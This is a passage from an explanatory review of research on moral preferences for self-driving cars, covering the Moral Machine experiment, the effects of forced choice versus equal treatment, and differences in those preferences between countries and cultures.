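Nobody in these studies bought a car, and answering a survey did not commit them to buying one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that their figures on willingness to buy captured opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last. The survey questions also left out most of what buyers care about, such as price and comfort, and described the buyer's own death in a way that a car dealer would not.

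The surveys may therefore exaggerate how much a crash rule would matter to buyers. In the invented town, a self-protecting car lowers its owner's yearly risk by one in a million, while roughly 100 in every million Americans die on the roads each year. A buyer who cared only about survival would do better to ask how often the car crashes. But questions about imagined purchases could also hide part of the gap, if people say they would buy the car that gives more weight to others and then choose the self-protecting one when their own child will ride in it.

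Driverless taxis, which now carry paying passengers in several cities, change the decision again. The rider accepts a risk for one trip, while the company chooses the rule for its whole fleet, within any legal limits on favoring passengers. Many people ride in these taxis without knowing whom the car would save, but that doesn't show they would ride in one they knew might sacrifice them. A more direct test would offer riders two services that differed only in their published crash rules and record which one they booked.

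### Whether a machine should decide at all

Someone can approve of a rule and still not want a machine to apply it. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), asked about 240 people in the United States and Canada who should make life-and-death decisions in a new car model. Some read that a human driver would make them, and others that a computer program would. Participants rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5. Other groups answered similar questions about parole, surgery and a missile strike:

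| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies on the road | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human to the machine every time. In the surgery and missile stories, both made the same decision with the same result, so fear that machines will choose badly can't fully explain the preference. It also persisted in stories that ended well. But the car received the highest rating of the four machines, just below the midpoint, which suggests that people were closer to undecided about cars than to firmly opposed.

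Bigman and Gray think the aversion arises partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated a supercomputer as somewhat less able to think than a human committee and far less able to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion, but that doesn't establish a cause. When a later study made a machine seem more able to feel, the aversion did not shrink, which counts against the idea that people object because machines seem unable to feel.

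People objected less when the machine only advised a human, or when the researchers made its greater expertise especially obvious. Limiting the machine to advice is little use when a car has a fraction of a second to act. Making its expertise obvious may be more promising, since a company can publish its cars' safety record.

These findings are compatible with the earlier experiments in which people wanted a human and a robot to make much the same choice. Those participants had to say what the robot should do and could not answer that it shouldn't be the one deciding.

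### Predicting a rule and wanting it

People are wary of machines even as advisers, which may be the role they accept most easily. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, with 1,008 participants, a human or AI adviser recommended for or against sacrificing one person to save several. People trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice. Participants who agreed with the AI were also less confident that they would agree with it next time than those who agreed with the human.

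Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when the plan used someone's death as a means, such as smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They trusted utilitarian advisers more when the death was a side effect. Much of this difference reflected whether participants agreed with the advice, since 70 percent favored the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and only 42 percent did in the others. After adjusting for agreement, Myers and Everett found somewhat less trust in utilitarian advisers in both kinds of case.

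In the second study, of 1,030 people, participants were less surprised by utilitarian advice when it came from an AI than from a human, and more surprised when an AI advised against the utilitarian choice. In the last study, 377 people were given descriptions of four advisers and chose the one most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5 percent) picked the adviser who always recommended killing one person to save the rest, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Participants put the most trust in the adviser who never recommended it.

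The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* says that people expect AI to be more utilitarian "but also trust it less for doing so." The studies don't support reading this to mean that people hold utilitarian advice against AI in particular. In the first study, the loss of trust did not reliably differ between human and AI advisers. In the second, after adjusting for agreement, the loss was larger for human advisers when the advice was to harm someone.

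Surprise shows what people predict, which can be more or less utilitarian than what they want. In the first survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, 67 percent thought carmakers would program cars to minimize casualties, while 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They predicted less utilitarian cars than they wanted, perhaps because they assumed companies would try to please buyers. Myers and Everett's participants predicted advisers that were more utilitarian than the ones they trusted most.

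Trust can also depend on consistency, not only on whether people agree with a rule. In Myers and Everett's last study, participants agreed least with the adviser that always recommended the killing. Yet they trusted it more than one that changed its advice for an irrelevant reason, whether the person deciding was a man or a woman. A car with an unpopular but predictable rule might earn more trust than one whose choices seem arbitrary, although the study tested only advice and nobody had to act on it.

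## The Moral Machine and the effect of forced choice

Surveys about buying and riding in self-driving cars varied a few details at a time, such as how many pedestrians were in danger or whose perspective the participant took. The Moral Machine, an online game that opened in June 2016, varied nine details. About 2.3 million people had played it by the end of 2017, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare the young over the old, women over men and executives over homeless people. Two psychologists objected in 2020 that most people reject these distinctions when a survey gives them that option. The evidence from both sides is now largely consistent on sex, fitness and social status but still conflicts on age.

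### How the game worked

In every Moral Machine scenario, a self-driving car's brakes suddenly fail, and it must either stay on course or swerve. Each outcome kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. The player sees a picture of each outcome, with skulls marking the characters who would die, and clicks on the outcome they prefer. The player cannot choose to treat the groups alike, and the scenario leaves no uncertainty about who the characters are or whether they will die.

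The game's 20 characters include boys, girls, a baby in a stroller, elderly people, athletes, "large" people, doctors, executives, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consists of 13 accidents. Twelve test the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two accidents for each feature, and the other is completely random. The game also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is riding in the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The characters and conditions can be combined into about 26 million different accidents.

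In the Moral Machine, "sparing the young" can mean sparing children or sparing younger adults over elderly ones. In an accident that tests age, both groups have the same number of people and the same mix of sexes, and each person in the younger group has an older counterpart in the other. A boy's counterpart may be a man or an elderly man, and a man in the younger group is matched with an elderly man.

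In a number accident, the two sides start out identical, and one side then gets between one and four extra characters (occasionally a dog or a cat). This is about the easiest case for saving the larger group, since everyone in the smaller group has a match in the larger one. In the boating accident, by contrast, saving more people meant abandoning the only innocent person.

### From choices to an average effect

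Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once and researchers then estimate how much each difference mattered. They measured this with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) proposed in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* and applied to choices about voting and immigration. It is the change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes, averaged over all the other features. For age, the formula is

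AMCE = Σ *p*(*t*) × [P(spared | young, *t*) − P(spared | old, *t*)].

Here *t* is one combination of the other features, such as pedestrians who are crossing on red in the car's path, and *p*(*t*) is its weight. For each combination, the researcher takes the share of younger groups that players spared and subtracts the share of older groups that they spared. The AMCE is the weighted average of these differences. The game assigned features at random, within its rules for pairing groups, so the result can't arise just because young characters happened to cross legally more often.

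The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that players spared the younger side in about 74.5 percent of age accidents and the older side in 25.5 percent. Each of these accidents has a younger and an older side, and the player spares exactly one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The AMCE is the difference between them. If *p* is the probability of sparing the younger side, then *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, which gives *p* = 0.745.

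The same conversion works for the other eight features. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine AMCEs:

| Preference | AMCE | Share of decisions in line with it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal crossers over illegal crossers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
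| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The first row is a useful check on the rest. Presumably very few people want a car to kill a person to save a dog, yet players spared the pets in about one accident in five. Some may have been following another rule, such as always staying on course or never sparing anyone who crosses on red. Others may have misread the small pictures or not answered seriously. Awad and colleagues found that most effects were larger among players who opened the written description of an accident, so unclear pictures probably made the measured effects a little smaller.

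The status result compares only executives with homeless people, because Awad and colleagues left doctors, criminals and pregnant women out of that calculation. They compared individual characters separately, using the random accidents with just one character on a side. Respondents most favored sparing the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were slightly less inclined to spare the criminal than the dog.

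### What the average can hide

It is tempting to read the age result as showing that three-quarters of people want cars to save the young. But an AMCE counts decisions, and so it mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly it affects their choices. At least three very different groups of players could produce the figure of 74.5 percent:

- Everyone spares the younger side about three times out of four, depending on the other details.
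- 49 percent of players always spare the younger side, and the other 51 percent ignore age and so spare each side half the time.
- 74.5 percent always spare the younger side, and the rest always spare the older side.

In the second group, a narrow majority doesn't want age to matter at all.

An AMCE can point the opposite way from what most people prefer, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* Suppose that four players in ten always spare women, while the other six spare men 55 percent of the time. Women then survive in 67 percent of accidents, and the AMCE is 0.34 in their favour, although most players lean toward men. The game's data help only a little with this problem, because a single session contains just two accidents designed to test each feature of the characters, too few to tell a firm rule from a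 slight leaning.

The average also covers situations that people judge very differently. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a reanalysis of the game's data, includes a set of accidents with female characters. Players spared the younger side in 87 to 94 percent of cases when the young were crossing legally, but in only 53 to 72 percent when they were crossing illegally. A programmer who knew only the AMCE for age would have little idea what players wanted when a girl crosses illegally.

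The average effects also depend on how much weight each kind of accident gets. The game showed accidents without traffic signals more often than the others, so Awad and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for this. They acknowledge that the game's mix of accidents doesn't reflect real traffic. If most real victims were crossing illegally, the average effect of age on real roads could be quite different from 0.49, even if people judged each accident the same way.

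We also can't tell from the nine AMCEs what a car should do when two strong preferences conflict. Awad and colleagues open their paper with such a case, asking whether a car should swerve onto a jaywalking teenager to spare three elderly passengers. The effects for number (0.51) and age (0.49) are almost equal, but they don't show whether players would save one child or two elderly people. Accidents that tested age had equal numbers on each side, and accidents that tested number had the same characters on both sides apart from the extras. Only the random accident in each session could set a few young people against a larger group of old ones.

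According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said that the project's original purpose was purely descriptive. Yet a group that included Awad and other members of the game's team proposed using the data to automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions. Other researchers use the nine AMCEs as a benchmark for language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). Both uses give the players' choices more authority than a descriptive study can support.

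### Who played the game

Moral Machine players heard about the website and chose to visit it, so they were not a random sample. They could also share their results with friends. Of the roughly 586,000 players who gave demographic information, only 27 percent were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

A huge sample doesn't correct for differences between the players and everyone else. The standard error for the age effect was 0.0008, which means only that chance hardly affected the estimate for the people who played. If people in their twenties are more willing than people in their seventies to sacrifice the old, another ten million young players would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for the population as a whole. The worldwide figures also give more weight to countries with many players, and preferences varied between countries.

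To test how much the makeup of their sample mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. They also found that players' own traits made little difference. For instance, both men and women spared women more often than men, though women had the stronger preference.

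These checks make it less likely that the results simply reflect the views of young men. But reweighting assumes that a 70-year-old woman who found the game online thinks like other women of her age, income and education. This may be false, because interest in the technology could affect both whether people play and how they answer.

Awad and colleagues suggest that their sample is close to the tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt self-driving cars first. That might make it useful to a carmaker, but it is a poor reason to treat the sample as representative of the public. Pedestrians who never buy such a car also bear the risk, and the players' preferences would determine which of them are hit. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

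### Offering equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine found a preference for unequal treatment because it gave players no way to choose equal treatment. A better sample of players would still have had to choose between the same two outcomes.

In the first study, 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom answered eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants randomly assigned to one group had to choose whose lives to favor, for example whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

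Among respondents who were forced to choose whom to save, 87.7 percent wanted to save women, but 97.9 percent of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. On age, 96.1 percent of the forced-choice group wanted to save the young. In the group that had the equal-treatment option, 77.3 percent chose it and only 22.2 percent wanted to save the young.

Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results match the game's in direction but not in size, though they describe the match as close. Players of the game spared women in only about 56 percent of the accidents that tested sex, while 87.7 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to spare women. Players could decide on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally or whether the car had to swerve, but Bigman and Gray's respondents had only sex to go on. A slight preference that rarely decides an accident in the game can then decide almost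 every answer. Most of the 87.7 percent may therefore have been breaking a tie, which would explain why so few people favoured women once they no longer had to choose.

Bigman and Gray also ask what would happen if the game made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. This is a strong argument against turning forced choices directly into policy. It doesn't show that every preference in the game is a similar bias, since people may think, for example, that having more years left to live is a good reason to save a child.

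In the first study, only the two unequal options mentioned killing, so some participants may have thought that equal treatment meant nobody would die. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the equal option therefore stated that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but the majority for ignoring age fell to 61.1 percent.

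Obedience to the law was the exception. In the second study, 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Bigman and Gray class this as a personal feature, but participants seem to have seen it differently from sex or status. That fits the boating experiments, in which fault mattered a great deal, although crossing on red is a much milder fault than crashing a boat while drunk. The majority was slim, and in the first study the equal option was the most popular answer even on this question.

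In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only structural features, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Most participants (89.9 percent) chose the first car. This is good evidence that people don't want a car that discriminates on all of these grounds at once. But the study forced people to accept or reject the personal features as a group. Someone who wanted to protect children but was appalled by favouring the rich couldn't choose a car that did only the former, and would probably have chosen the one that ignored both age and status. The 89.9 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many people want cars to ignore age in particular.

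### The reply from the game's creators

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published with the critique, Awad and colleagues (2020) accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can change the results, and that players had no way to ask explicitly for equality. But they argued that players could still have acted on a preference for equality. Someone who thought cars should ignore age could decide by the traffic signal or the car's path instead. If millions had done so, they argued, the effect of age would have vanished.

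This is partly convincing. The effects of sex and fitness were small, as one would expect if many players ignored them, while the effect of age was large. But age takes some effort to ignore when the screen shows three children opposite three elderly people. A player with no other firm rule may choose by the most obvious difference, as participants in Bigman and Gray's forced group apparently did with sex. The game records the same choice for that player as for one who would want every car programmed to favor children.

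Awad and colleagues also criticized the wording of the equal option, pointing out that Bigman and Gray could have described the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. The second study used less flattering wording than the first, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A change that large means that neither 77.3 nor 61.1 percent is a stable measure of how many people want cars to ignore age. The objection matters much less for sex, where over 90 percent chose equality with either wording.

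Their main evidence came from an unpublished part of the game. After a session, players could adjust nine sliders, one for each preference, to help the researchers understand their decisions. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, so a player could ask for equal treatment by setting it in the middle. Each slider started at a rough estimate based on the player's choices. Of the players who saw this page, 585,531, or more than 99 percent, moved at least one slider.

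The final slider positions still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. For sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was the middle. The sliders clearly conflicted with the game only on social status, where players had spared executives over homeless people but most often set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues conceded that the choices in the game may have revealed an implicit bias, and that players would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

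The sliders have weaknesses of their own. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair note that people like to be consistent, so players may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. The starting positions made this worse, because a player who had spared the young found the age slider already set towards sparing the young. Awad and colleagues also analysed only the players who had moved each slider, and found much the same pattern. But players who moved a slider a little may still have been influenced by where it started. The midpoint also had no label, so some players may not have realised that it meant equal treatment. The people who answered were also a self-selected part of an already self-selected group.

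Despite these problems, the two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Bigman and Gray's surveys and the sliders both indicate that people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or social status. The critique was clearly right that the forced choices were misleading about status. On age, the surveys and the sliders give opposite results, and each method is biased towards the result it produced.

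### What equal treatment would make the car do

"Treat the lives of men and women equally" doesn't specify which way a car should steer. One participant may picture a car that tosses a coin, and another a car that stays in its lane without checking who is there. The ambiguity is worse when the groups differ in size, as they did in the boating accident. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7 percent of participants wanted cars to treat larger and smaller groups equally, but this ambiguity makes it hard to say what they had in mind.

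Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, try to clear this up by separating two questions. They use "impartiality" to mean only that a car must not consider the victims' personal characteristics. The car then needs a second rule for what to do, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next.

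The 102 participants considered three accidents, involving a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. They saw each accident three times and could favour either victim or choose a third option, which was different each time: staying on course, random choice or alternation. When the third option was staying on course, 76 percent chose it over favouring either victim, compared with 67 percent for random choice and 61 percent for alternation.

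The kind of victim made a larger difference. Averaged over the three rules, 90 percent of answers were impartial between the man and the woman, and 74 percent between the doctor and the homeless person. Only 41 percent were impartial between the child and the elderly person, and the other 59 percent favoured the child. Bigman's later study thus found a majority for saving the young, whereas his surveys with Gray had found a majority for equal treatment.

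The table compares the results. The first row counts decisions and the others count people's answers, so only large differences between the first row and the rest are informative. Where a source gives only the share of people who wanted equal treatment, the table shows the largest share that could have favoured women.

| Question format | Favoured the young | Favoured women | Favoured the larger group |
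|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 74.5% | 56% | 75.5% |
| Bigman and Gray, forced choice | 96.1% | 87.7% | 99.6% |
| Bigman and Gray, equal option, first wording | 22.2% | 2.1% at most | 60.0% |
| Bigman and Gray, equal option, second wording | 38.8% | 7.4% at most | 81.6% |
| Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, specific impartial rule | 58.8% | 10.5% at most | Not asked |

Support for favouring women drops sharply when people can choose to treat both sexes equally, and it stays low however researchers word that option. Support for saving more lives also falls but remains a majority throughout. Support for saving the young ranges from 22 to 96 percent, rising as the equal option becomes more explicit about what the car would do. Some people may favour treating young and old equally in general but hesitate when it means killing a child. However, the studies also differed in their samples and in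 other wording, and the last one was small. The results do not yet establish majority support either for saving the young or for ignoring age.

### Anger at deliberate discrimination

Carmakers must also deal with public reaction to policies that the public didn't choose. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara studied this reaction in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021). According to the summary by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, participants were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when the victims weren't from the group they favoured. Cars that killed members of the same groups at random caused less outrage.

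De Freitas and Cikara take this to mean that people prefer random choice to deliberate selection. Paulo and his coauthors think that people care about impartiality, and that random choice happened to be the impartial option available. Their results support this reading, since staying on course, which is impartial but not random, was more popular than random choice. But people may also have preferred staying on course because the car then doesn't swerve into anyone.

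Outrage is closer to blame than to a judgment about what a car should do, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the game's. A person could click to spare the child in a single accident and still be angry at a company that programmed its cars to hit the older person. This makes the original paper's advice look incomplete. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who give children no special status will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. De Freitas and Cikara's findings suggest that a company would also face anger if it gave children priority and its car then killed a grandmother by design.

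## How expectations differ between countries and cultures

The Moral Machine's worldwide figures combine the choices of players from countries such as Finland and Pakistan, who may want quite different things from a car. Awad and colleagues therefore also calculated the nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for individual countries. They found that countries differed mainly in how strongly players held a preference, not in which side they favoured.

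### Three groups of countries

The analysis covered the 130 countries with at least 100 players. Awad and colleagues converted each country's AMCEs into standard scores, which measure how far a country lies above or below the average country. Suppose the AMCE for age averages 0.45 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A country at 0.50 then scores +1, and a country at 0.35 scores −2. Each country ends up with nine such scores, and the distance between countries A and B is

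*d* = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₉ − *b*₉)²].

The clustering method starts with every country in a group of its own. At each step it merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups, and the record of these mergers forms a tree. The researchers identified three large branches:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries, whether Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox. The Scandinavian countries form a smaller group inside it, as do the Commonwealth countries.
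- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, plus France and some territories with a history of French rule or influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and strongest in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than players elsewhere, and unusually strong preferences for women and for fit people. In all three clusters, players had a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people who crossed legally.

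The method often grouped neighbouring countries together, even though it used no information about geography or religion. But the labels are loose, since the Eastern cluster includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes both France and Peru. This kind of analysis produces groups from almost any data, and a researcher can cut the tree into more or fewer of them. Awad and colleagues tried other clustering methods and numbers of groups, and described their pattern as fairly robust.

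Standard scores also give all nine preferences equal weight. The preference for staying on course was very weak worldwide, yet it counts as much towards the distance between two countries as the preference for saving more people. So two countries can be far apart partly because of differences that would seldom change what a car should do.

### Why a weaker preference is not a reversal

If a country has a negative standard score for age, its players favoured the young less than the international average, but they may still have spared the young more often than the old. For example, a country far below the average might have an AMCE for age of 0.30, which means its players spared the younger side in 65 percent of age accidents. In a country with an AMCE of 0.60, players spared the younger side in 80 percent.

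The project's website invites a similar mistake because it rescales the results for 117 countries. On each preference, the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE).

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for four countries:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
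|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Scores in each row are relative to that row's lowest and highest countries. Japan's score of 0.00 means that its players had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 countries, though they may still have preferred to do so. Mexico's scores don't show that its players cared more about age than about numbers, because the two rows have different lowest and highest countries. These distinctions matter because researchers now compare language models with the game's national results, as in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024).

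Players in two countries can both prefer sparing the young over the old and more lives over fewer, yet disagree when these preferences conflict, because the strength of each preference differs between countries. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, players with a strong preference for the young and a weak one for larger groups might want it to spare the child, while players in the other country might want it to spare the two elderly people.

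### What predicts a country's preferences

Awad and colleagues then looked for features of a country that correlated with its players' choices. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares countries' rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Countries with | Tended to show | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| More individualistic cultures | Stronger preferences for larger groups and for the young | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Stronger rule of law, or higher income per person | A stronger preference for people crossing legally | About 0.3 |
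| More economic inequality | A stronger preference for executives over homeless people | About 0.4 |
| Better health and survival for women relative to men | A stronger preference for women | About 0.3 |
| Greater cultural distance from the United States | Preferences less like those of American players | 0.49 |

The measure of cultural distance comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. With a correlation of 0.49, cultural distance accounts for about a quarter (0.49² ≈ 0.24) of the variation in how countries rank on moral distance from the United States. The link is substantial but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

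The result for the rule of law is consistent with the finding that all three clusters favoured legal crossers equally, because countries also vary within each cluster. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions see more rule-breaking and so tolerate it more. Alternatively, poorer countries may have fewer safe places to cross, which would make crossing illegally less of a fault.

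None of these correlations establishes a cause. Rich countries tend to have individualistic cultures and effective courts, and more of their people are online, so it is hard to separate the effects of these features. Awad and colleagues report that their results held when they controlled for several possible confounders, but they could control only for what they had measured. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador don't provide three independent tests of a theory. A correlation between countries may also not hold between people. Even if players in unequal countries favour executives, the players who most accept inequality may not be the ones doing so. Awad and colleagues say that they did not try to identify the mechanisms behind the correlations.

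### Trolley problems with human agents

The same website offered a "Classic" mode with three trolley problems, in which a man, not a machine, decides whether to sacrifice one person to save five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people. In every country, participants endorsed the sacrifice most often in the switch case (81 percent, averaged across countries), less often in Thomson's loop case (72 percent) and least often in the footbridge case (51 percent).

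Although the order was the same everywhere, support for a sacrifice varied considerably. Americans were much more willing to endorse one than Chinese or Japanese participants, as earlier studies had also found. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so comparing the United States with either country exaggerates the gap between East and West.

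Awad and colleagues paid particular attention to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, people tend to keep the same friends for life and have more to lose by alienating them. Studies in Western countries have found that people who endorse sacrifices in trolley problems seem less trustworthy to others, so endorsing one may be riskier where friends are hard to replace. As predicted, support for the sacrifice was higher in countries with higher relational mobility, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The correlations held after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. But nobody had shown that endorsing a sacrifice damages a person's reputation in societies with low mobility. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the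 Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, looked more directly at others' opinions. They asked small online samples of English and Chinese people how likely they would be to act, and how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable. Chinese participants were less likely than English ones to say they would flip the switch. Both groups rated the action's acceptability to others higher than their own likelihood of acting, and this gap was larger among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey infer that Chinese participants paid more attention to what others would think. The larger gap doesn't clearly support that, because people who closely followed others' opinions might be expected to show a smaller one.

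*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in 45 countries, again with human agents. The experiments tested the effects of physical force and of intending the victim's death, two features that the ordinary footbridge case combines. Physical force affected judgments in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. In Western countries its effect also depended on whether the death was intended, but the evidence for this was inconclusive elsewhere. Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism and people's judgments. Individualism did predict a preference for saving more people in the Moral Machine, but there the car had to kill someone either way, whereas the person in a trolley problem can refuse to act.

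### Robots in Japan and the United States

If people in Japan are reluctant to endorse a sacrifice because they worry about reputation, they might be less reluctant when the agent is a robot, because a robot has no friendships to lose. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) predicted that Japanese participants would be more willing to let a robot than a human make the sacrifice, but expected no such difference among Americans.

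Their first experiment gave the mine-train story to 503 Japanese adults and compared the answers with the American data from 2015. The second tested 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers at about the same time. It used a version in which the agent can stop the train only by opening a chute, which also drops a miner to his death. The table shows how many people thought the sacrifice morally permissible:

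| Participants | Human agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, switch | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| United States, switch (2015 data) | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| Japan, chute | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| United States, chute | 56.8% | 54.8% |

Komatsu and colleagues conclude that only the second experiment supported their prediction, because Americans also seemed more permissive towards the robot in the first comparison. But the Japanese gap between human and robot was 10 or 11 points both times. The American gap changed, and the 2015 data came from only 127 people. Japan may therefore be an exception to the usual finding that people want much the same choice from a human and a robot.

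Countries may also disagree less about robots than about humans. In the table, Americans and Japanese differed by 17 points over what the human could do in the chute story, but by only 4 over what the robot could do. If this pattern holds generally, trolley studies with human agents overstate how much countries disagree about machines. The switch story offers much weaker support, since the two countries differed by about 11 points over the human and 9 over the robot.

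Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. When the agent left the chute closed and let four miners die, participants blamed the robot more than the human, with average ratings of 23.7 and 14.3. When the agent opened the chute, they blamed the two almost equally, at about 42 for the robot and 41 for the human. Americans gave more blame overall, but the extra blame for a robot that left the chute closed did not reliably differ between the countries. This extra blame was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, partly because there were fewer of them. In both countries, people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent hadn't opened it blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

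Some participants refused to treat the robot as a moral agent. In the second experiment, 25.1 percent of Americans who read about the robot took this view, compared with 18.7 percent of Japanese participants. Komatsu and colleagues left these people out of the other comparisons. This removed people only from the robot groups, and a larger share of them in the United States, so it could have affected the differences between countries. The Japanese students averaged 21 years old and the Americans 37, so a difference that looks cultural could come from age, or from comparing students with online workers.

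### Studies of vehicles in East Asia

Rhim, Lee and Lee (2020) interviewed 33 Koreans and 37 Canadians about unavoidable crashes. They sorted the participants' reasoning into three types, which they called altruist, non-determinist and deontologist. These 70 interviews can't establish how common each type is in Korea or Canada.

Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, predict that vehicle users from Eastern cultures will tend to judge crash dilemmas more by context than Western users will. The prediction comes from theories of moral reasoning, not from an experiment. The paper also describes a crash scenario more realistic than those in the Moral Machine. A truck driver sees a car changing lanes into the truck's path. If the truck driver brakes and turns right, the car's careless driver dies and the truck driver has a minor injury. If the truck leaves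 the road and hits a utility pole, the truck driver is seriously injured but everyone else is unharmed. A person's answer could depend on who was at fault, on whether anyone dies or on self-interest.

Studies in a single country can show whether findings from North America or Europe hold elsewhere. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese university, with 254 and 269 participants. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver, much as Bigman and Gray had found in the United States and Canada. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026), 1,032 Koreans chose between self-driving cars that differed in their ethical rule, safety and legal liability. The chance of an accident and who would be liable mattered more to them than the ethical rule. Knowing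 that people in a country prefer to save the young may therefore do little to help a carmaker predict which cars they would buy.

### Translation, internet access and sample size

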